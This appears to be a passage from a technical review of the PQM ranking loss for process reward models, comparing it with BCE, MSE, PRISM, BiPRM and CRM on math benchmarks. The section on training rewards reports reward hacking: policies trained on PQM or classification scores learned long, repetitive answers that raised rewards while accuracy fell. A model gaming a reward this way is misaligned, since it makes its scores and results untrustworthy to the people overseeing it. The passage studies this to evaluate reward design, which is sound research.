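| PQM score | −0.308 | −0.053 | −0.070 | −5.445 | −5.493 | −6.164 | −6.811 |
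| PQM as a probability | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

At the error, the BCE probability falls from 0.848 to 0.628, and PQM's falls from 0.482 to 0.004. PQM's scores also keep falling from step 4 to step 7, although the ranking loss doesn't rank wrong steps against each other.

This pattern doesn't always hold. In another of Li and Li's examples, about perfect cubes, PQM gives −5.47 to the first error and −1.84 to a step six lines later that contains only a claim of success. Taking the lowest step score protects against this, since a later, higher score can't cancel the low one.

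Li and Li also report that PQM and the BCE-trained scorer put the steps in the same order in only 29.18% of test solutions, and that the two never ranked all the candidate solutions to a question identically. These figures are weak evidence of a real difference, because swapping two steps with nearly equal scores counts as a disagreement, and the steps of a seven-step solution have 5,040 possible orders. With up to 128 solutions per question, even two scorers trained in the same way would rarely agree on the whole list.

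### Scores that are not probabilities

PQM's scores are not accurate log-odds, as the previous section noted. In the solution above, even the three correct steps get probabilities below one half. The fixed anchor is one cause, because it treats every question as one that the policy model solves half the time. The margin is another. Suppose solutions had a single step, and steps of a certain kind had the label correct half the time. Leaving out the divisor, the average loss for a score $s$ would be

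$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-s}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{s+\zeta}),$$

which is smallest at $s = -\zeta/2$. With $\zeta = 4$ the best score is −2, a probability of 0.12 where the truth is 0.5. With $\zeta = 0$ the formula is ordinary BCE, and the best score is 0, which is accurate.

None of this has to harm a best-of-n test, which uses only the order of the scores. All solutions to a question share the same true $Q_0$ because they start from the same place, so replacing it with 0 shifts all their scores by the same unknown amount. Squeezing or stretching all the scores in the same way doesn't change the winner either. Li and Li print PQM's scores for five of Llama's solutions to the square-root equation, including the one above.

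| Final answer | First error | Score at first error | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | – | – | −1.41 |
| No solution | Step 3 | −1.28 | −3.64 |
| 5 and −1 | Step 3 | −4.88 | −6.38 |
| 1 or 5 | Step 4 | −4.38 | −6.50 |
| 5 and 1 | Step 4 | −5.45 | −6.81 |

PQM would pick the correct solution by a clear margin. It largely missed the first error in the second row, where the solution expands a square incorrectly, and scored that step higher than the last step of the correct solution. The pick is still right because a later step in the incorrect solution scored −3.64.

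The scores need care in uses that depend on their actual values. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject step 1 of the seven-step solution, so anyone using PQM to locate errors has to choose a lower one. It also isn't safe to compare scores between an easy question and a hard one, or to add scores up across solutions.

### What the loss needs from labels

The ranking loss needs each step labelled correct or wrong, and takes the rest of the order from the steps' positions in the solution. It does not use success rates, so a step from which all eight rollouts succeed and one from which only one of eight succeeds both count as correct. If the second comes later, the loss ranks it higher. The labels are therefore easy to supply, but the order among correct steps is assumed from the theorem and is not measured for the particular solution.

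PQM could therefore be trained on human labels as well as rollout labels, and the format of PRM800K suits the loss. Its labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so each solution has at most one step labelled wrong. The ranking loss and the first-error version are then the same formula, and the full loss differs from them only in its divisor. PRM800K also lacks the doubtful labels after the first error that led Li and Li to shorten the loss. Anyone using the dataset would have to decide how to treat its neutral steps, because there is no reason to score a valid step that makes no progress above the step before it. Li and Li trained only on Math-Shepherd, so their experiments don't show how PQM performs with human labels.

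### Comparing alternative next steps

All the comparisons so far are between steps of one solution. In Math-Shepherd the wrong steps of a solution always follow the correct ones, so the ranking loss never sees a correct and a wrong step at the same position. Li and Li extend their theory to that case in an appendix. Corollary D.1 takes two solutions that share $t-1$ correct steps and then continue with a correct step, $c$, and a wrong one, $w$:

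$$Q_t^{w} \ll Q_0 < Q_1 < \dots < Q_{t-1} < Q_t^{c}.$$

Corollary D.2 covers a solution that is correct throughout, with a wrong alternative at every step:

$$Q_H^{w} < \dots < Q_1^{w} \ll Q_0 < Q_1^{c} < \dots < Q_H^{c}.$$

The four-step example in the previous section fits this order, since later wrong steps leave a lower chance of success. Li and Li point out that methods for training policy models on pairs of steps generally compare only the steps within each pair and ignore the order along the solution. They propose basing such methods on the larger ranking but don't test this.

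Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trained a scorer on the comparison within pairs. Their method, PRISM, takes a correct and a wrong next step after the same beginning and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(r^{\text{pos}} - r^{\text{neg}}\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r^{\text{pos}}$ and $r^{\text{neg}}$ are the scores of the two steps. This is Plackett–Luce for two items, with no margin and no anchor.

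Their aim is to reduce false positives, which are wrong steps that the scorer accepts. They argue that these do more harm in best-of-n than false negatives, the correct steps or solutions that it rejects. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole solutions, a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the scorer has false-positive rate $\alpha$ and false-negative rate $\beta$. As $n$ grows, the accuracy of the pick approaches

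$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the limit is 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the limit is below 1, and false negatives lower it further. Real scorers make both kinds of error. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is 83% when $\beta = 0$ and 78% when $\beta = 0.3$.

Agrawal and colleagues built about 26,000 pairs from the labels in PRM800K. They raised the total to roughly 220,000 by using later steps of the same solution as wrong next steps, because such a step comes too early even if it is true. They trained on easy pairs before hard ones, judging difficulty by the gap between the scores, and left out pairs that the scorer ranked the wrong way round. That makes training more stable, but it excludes from the training data some of the mistakes the method is meant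 to correct.

They started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer that Zhang and colleagues had released, and tested the results on PRMBench.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Classification loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The full method cut false positives by 22 points and roughly tripled false negatives. To isolate the effect of the loss, Agrawal and colleagues also trained the scorer on identical data with each loss. It accepted 67.3% of wrong steps with the classification loss and 61.8% with the pairwise loss, a drop of 5.5 points. The 22-point drop also depended on the added pairs.

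A stricter scorer accepts fewer wrong steps because it accepts fewer steps overall, and raising the original model's cut-off would have the same effect without any training. Agrawal and colleagues tested for this by varying the cut-off, and found that PRISM gave a better balance between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones on PRMBench. The results were less favourable on ProcessBench, where average F1 over the four parts fell from about 73 to 72. On the OlympiadBench part, the share of errors located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

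PRISM supports training on comparisons in general, but Agrawal and colleagues did not include PQM's loss among the methods they compared. The two methods also treat some steps differently. If a solution to a quadratic equation jumps straight to the correct root, PRISM's added pairs treat the jump as a wrong step, but by PQM's definition it would have a very high Q-value, because almost nothing is left that could go wrong.

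## How well the ranking loss works in the original and later tests

Li and Li tested PQM mainly by best-of-n. They trained each scorer on solutions from Math-Shepherd, starting from DeepSeek-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The test questions came from MATH500 and from GSM-Plus, a set of 2,400 school-level word problems altered slightly to test whether models can still solve them. The three policy models each generated 128 solutions to every question, and the scorers picked from 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them.

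The tests compared PQM with an ORM, a PRM trained with BCE, and two PRMs trained with mean squared error (MSE), which penalises the squared distance between a score and its label. One MSE model was trained on Math-Shepherd's yes-or-no labels. The other was trained on continuous labels from a tree search over possible continuations, and it did worse than the first in 27 of 30 comparisons.

### The original best-of-n results

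The table averages accuracy, in percent, over the five values of n. The MSE column is for yes-or-no labels.

| Test and policy model | Random pick | ORM | MSE | BCE | PQM (ζ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 36.2 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| MATH500, MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 27.2 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| MATH500, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.8 |
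| GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath-13B | 43.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| GSM-Plus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 67.9 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.8 |

PQM beat BCE in 29 of the 30 separate comparisons behind these averages, usually by 1 to 4 points. The paper's introduction highlights the largest gain over BCE in the results, 11.6 points, from 39.8% to 51.4%. This was on Llama's MATH500 solutions at n = 128, with the margin ζ set to 2. With ζ = 4, PQM gets 47.8% on the same solutions. At n = 8, the gain with ζ = 2 is 4 points. On MetaMath's MATH500 solutions at n = 128, PQM with ζ = 4 raises accuracy from BCE's 42.0% to 44.6%, but with ζ = 2 it gets 41.2%, slightly less than BCE.

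BCE was also an unusually weak baseline on Llama's solutions. As n grew from 8 to 128, its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 39.8% while PQM's rose from 47.6% to 51.4%, so half of the growth in the gap between them came from BCE getting worse. At n = 128, the ORM was more accurate than BCE, at 43.2%.

The gains of about 3 points on GSM-Plus are less striking but more reliable, because the test has 2,400 questions. The standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1 point, compared with 2.2 points on MATH500. Any scorer had less room to help with Llama's GSM-Plus solutions, since a randomly chosen solution was already right 68% of the time.

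### Beam search, backbones and smaller training sets

In beam search, the policy model generates several possible next steps, the scorer keeps the partial solutions it scores highest, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. Li and Li kept eight partial solutions at a time and tested two policy models on MATH500.

| Scorer guiding the search | Accuracy with Eurus-7B-SFT | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
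|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| BCE | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| PQM | 29.2% | 31.6% |

In beam search, PQM scored about 5 points higher than BCE with both models, a larger gain than in most of the best-of-n tests. This result is a useful addition to the best-of-n tests because beam search compares unfinished solutions, so the scorer can't rely on whether the final answer looks right.

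The choice of backbone affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. With ζ = 4 and Llama's 128 solutions, PQM's accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 39.4% with Qwen2-Math-1.5B to 55.0% with the reinforcement-trained version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. The instruction-tuned version of the small Qwen model reached 51.0%, ahead of two MetaMath backbones with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Li and Li trained only PQM on these other backbones, so the comparison doesn't show whether PQM also outperforms BCE on them.

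The PQM paper also trained both scorers on random samples of Math-Shepherd and concluded that PQM needs less data. Oddly, with a quarter or half of the data, both scorers did worse than a random pick at n = 128 for every policy model. With three-quarters, PQM's accuracy on Llama's solutions rose from 32.6% to 46.0% and BCE's from 29.0% to 38.8%. A smaller sample also means fewer training updates, so the shorter runs may have ended before the scorers had learned much. The comparison at three-quarters is more informative. PQM trained on that much data beat BCE trained on all of it for Llama's solutions (46.0% against 39.8%), roughly matched it for MuggleMath's, and scored 4 points lower for MetaMath's.

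Combining PQM with self-consistency, which picks the most common final answer among the samples, improved accuracy further. The improvement was largest for Llama, whose samples agree on the right answer more often. Even with the best scorer, accuracy was far below the highest possible, which is the share of questions with at least one correct sampled solution.

### A retest on the same solutions

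*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiPRM, which reads the steps both forwards and backwards and combines the two scores. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary forward-reading PRMs with BCE, MSE and the ranking loss on three backbones. They trained all the models on Math-Shepherd and tested them on the same sets of solutions that Li and Li had used. The forward-reading PRMs provide an independent test of PQM, because the researchers had no stake in which loss did best.

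Three backbones, three policy models and two test sets make 18 settings. The ranking loss beat BCE in 17 of them but beat MSE, a plain squared-error loss on the same yes-or-no labels, in only 11. Averaged over all 18, accuracy was 44.5% for the ranking loss, 44.3% for MSE and 41.7% for BCE. So the advantage over BCE held up, but MSE did about as well as the ranking loss.

The next table shows the retest results with the DeepSeek backbone, which Li and Li used in their main experiments. The numbers in brackets are the changes from the original averages, using those with ζ = 4 for the ranking loss.

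| Test and policy model | BCE | MSE | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath | 31.6 (−6.9) | 34.2 (−2.6) | 32.2 (−8.6) |
| MATH500, MuggleMath | 25.1 (−8.6) | 31.4 (−0.4) | 28.5 (−7.3) |
| MATH500, Llama | 40.2 (−1.5) | 42.5 (+2.8) | 40.6 (−7.3) |
| GSM-Plus, MetaMath | 53.3 (−7.6) | 56.3 (−2.2) | 54.8 (−9.2) |
| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath | 53.6 (−6.9) | 56.5 (−1.6) | 55.3 (−8.3) |
| GSM-Plus, Llama | 68.9 (−2.7) | 70.1 (−1.5) | 70.8 (−2.0) |

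On Llama's MATH500 solutions, where Li and Li had reported their headline result, the ranking loss's lead over BCE shrank from 6.1 points in the original test to 0.3 in the later one. MSE came close to its original results, while BCE and the ranking loss both fell well short of theirs.

The training settings are a likely cause. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 15 times the rate that Li and Li list for their ablations. Their settings also imply 64 solutions per update, against 2,048 in those ablations, so their scorers went through many more updates, and noisier ones. Such training can damage a backbone's existing abilities. In the retest, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek scorer trained with the ranking loss did worse on MATH500 than one built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for all three policy models. This is only a hint of such damage, because the two backbones come from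 different families.

The loss may also have differed. The sum in the BiPRM paper's formula starts at the first correct step, which leaves out the anchor's own term. That term directly pushes wrong steps below the anchor, and it is the only term for a solution with no correct steps. If the code follows the printed formula, the model learns nothing from such solutions. No experiment separates the effect of this difference from that of the learning rate.

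A weak scorer can make best-of-n less accurate as n grows, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a wrong solution that the scorer rates too highly. This happened with the smallest backbone, Rho-Math-1B. On Llama's MATH500 solutions, accuracy with the ranking loss fell from 39.0% at n = 8 to 31.8% at n = 128, below the 37.4% from picking a solution at random. With BCE, it fell to 27.0%.

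### PQM against a probability model

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, retrained PQM as a rival to their own method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). At each step, CRM estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was still right before. The probability that the whole solution of $T$ steps is right is then

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

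CRM learns from both the final answer and the position of the first error. Like PQM, it links the steps of a solution to each other, but its scores can be read directly as probabilities.

PQM and an ordinary classification PRM performed about equally well in best-of-n selection. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested both methods with two backbones on MATH500 and GSM-Plus, using solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across the 20 combinations of backbone, test and n, PQM scored higher in 10, lower in 9 and the same in one. The results depended largely on the backbone. On GSM-Plus, PQM scored higher at every n with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and lower at every n with Llama-3.1-8B.

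A further test on MATH500 used solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, one of Li and Li's policy models. PQM beat the classification PRM at every n, by 2.2 points on average, almost exactly the original gain for that model. PQM picked a correct solution for 40.4% of the questions when choosing among 128. At least one of the 128 was correct for 80.4% of the questions, which is the highest score any method could get by choosing among them.

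PQM also beat the classification PRM in beam search, though by less than in the original paper. It scored higher in 20 of 24 settings on MATH500 and Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, but by only 0.8 points on average. CRM did better than both in most settings. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the backbone and 100 samples, CRM reached 63.0% on MATH500, compared with 58.8% for PQM and 58.0% for the classification PRM.

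Outside mathematics, Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained scorers on step labels from several subjects. PQM beat classification in 11 of 15 comparisons. Its gains were clearest in health, and it lost consistently only in business.

The researchers who compared PQM with CRM argue that PQM's scores can't be compared between solutions, because PQM learns only the order of the steps within each one. The fixed anchor makes scores comparable between solutions to the same question, but not between solutions to different questions. When the researchers ranked the solutions to all questions together, CRM placed the correct ones nearer the top than PQM did.

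### PQM's scores as training rewards

In the same paper, Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested PQM in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems, with step scores from one scorer as the only reward. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, the models solved about 37% of the problems when trained with either PQM or the classification PRM, and about 49% when trained with CRM. A model rewarded only for correct final answers solved 44%.

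With both PQM and the classification PRM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy on MATH500 fell. The models had learned to write long, repetitive answers. One response to an arithmetic sequence problem began sensibly, then repeated its headings and finally the fragment "Let9" over and over.

The design of the reward probably contributed to this. Training added up the scores of all the remaining steps, and Jia and colleagues had proved that a sum of Q-values can favour the wrong policy. If the scores are positive, a longer answer also gets a higher total reward. Replacing PQM's scores with their logarithms made the answers much shorter instead, and the average accuracy stayed at about 36%. These results are evidence against using PQM's raw scores as rewards, but they don't test the use of advantages, which the theory behind PQM supports.

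### Why best-of-n can reward a scorer that does not check steps

Best-of-n evaluation judges the chosen solution by its final answer, so a scorer can do well without finding errors in the reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who compared PRMs trained on different kinds of labels, point out that policy models often reach correct answers through flawed steps. A lenient scorer that picks such a solution gets full credit, while a strict one that rejects it gains nothing and may lose a point. They also found that many PRMs give their lowest score to the final-answer step. When a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, these PRMs behave much like ORMs.

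The examples that Li and Li print for PQM show the same pattern. In all five scored solutions to the square-root equation, the last step has the lowest score, even in the correct solution.

Two scorers can be almost equally good at choosing among solutions but differ in how well they locate errors. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained one scorer on both step labels and final-answer labels, and another of the same design on final-answer labels alone. Their average best-of-n accuracy on MATH500 was almost the same, at 74.4% and 74.2%. On ProcessBench, where the scorer has to locate the first error, the scorer trained on both kinds of label had an F1 of 65.8, compared with 56.2 for the other.

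BiPRM's results suggest that best-of-n depends little on which step gets the lowest score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried scoring each of MetaMath's solutions by its highest-scoring step instead of its lowest. Average accuracy with the ranking loss was 44.4% by the highest step and 44.1% by the lowest, while with BCE it fell from 42.7% to 39.6%. These results might not hold for an ordinary PRM, because BiPRM reads in both directions and an early step's score can therefore already reflect a later error.

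### Finding the first error

Experts marked the errors in ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, which cover four sets of problems, from school-level GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. If a scorer locates the first error in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and accepts a share $b$ of the correct ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

In Lee and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a BCE-trained scorer located 22.2% of the errors and accepted 85.0% of the correct solutions. Its F1 was 35.2, much closer to the lower figure.

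The two direct tests of the ranking loss on ProcessBench gave conflicting results. In the BiPRM study, ordinary PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 23.8 with the ranking loss, 28.7 with BCE and 21.3 with MSE. The ranking loss beat BCE on GSM8K, 43.0 to 37.8, but did worse on the three harder sets. When the researchers merged and split steps at random, scores fell by about 1.5 points with both the ranking loss and BCE. The ranking loss was therefore no more sensitive than BCE to how a solution is divided into steps, even though it orders steps by their positions.

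Lee and colleagues found that the ranking loss performed much better than the other losses when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 80,000 solutions. They compared three losses, each with ordinary rollout labels and with their own labels, which measure how much a step changes the probability a language model assigns to the right answer. PRMBench tests how well a model judges steps in nine respects, including redundancy, circular logic and missing premises. The MATH500 column gives best-of-8 accuracy in percent.

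| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | BCE | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Rollouts | MSE | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Rollouts | Ranking | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Probability shift | BCE | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Probability shift | MSE | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Probability shift | Ranking | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

With rollout labels, models trained with the ranking loss were 10 points better than those trained with BCE at finding the first error, but slightly worse at picking solutions. On MATH500, the difference in picking solutions was seven questions, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also scored each solution by the average of its step scores, whereas Li and Li used the lowest step score, and an average can hide a single very low score.

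The two studies may disagree partly because of the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would put PQM at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on each dataset, which removes this disadvantage but somewhat inflates the results for every loss. The BiPRM paper mentions no such adjustment when describing its test. The studies also used different backbones and rollouts, and Lee and colleagues describe their loss only as "pairwise ranking", so it may not match Li and Li's formula exactly.

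Lee and colleagues conclude that their gains come mainly from better labels rather than from a particular loss. The PRMBench results clearly support this. Changing the labels raised the score by 11 to 20 points, while changing the loss moved it by at most 7. The ProcessBench results fit the conclusion less well. The best score in the table came from training with the ranking loss on ordinary rollout labels, and switching to the new labels lowered it by 2 points.

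All these scores are low compared with those of stronger PRMs. Agrawal and colleagues measured an average F1 of about 73 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Gan and colleagues report 65.8 for a 4-billion-parameter scorer trained on a fifth of PRM800K's human-labelled solutions and a larger set with final-answer labels. These scorers differ from the PQM versions in both training data and loss, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss.

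Gan and colleagues discuss PQM but don't include it in their tests. They object that PQM and CRM treat everything after the first error as wrong, although a model may notice a mistake and correct it. Their own scorer estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Removing the repair probability lowered F1 on ProcessBench from 65.8 to 64.5 and beam search accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9%.
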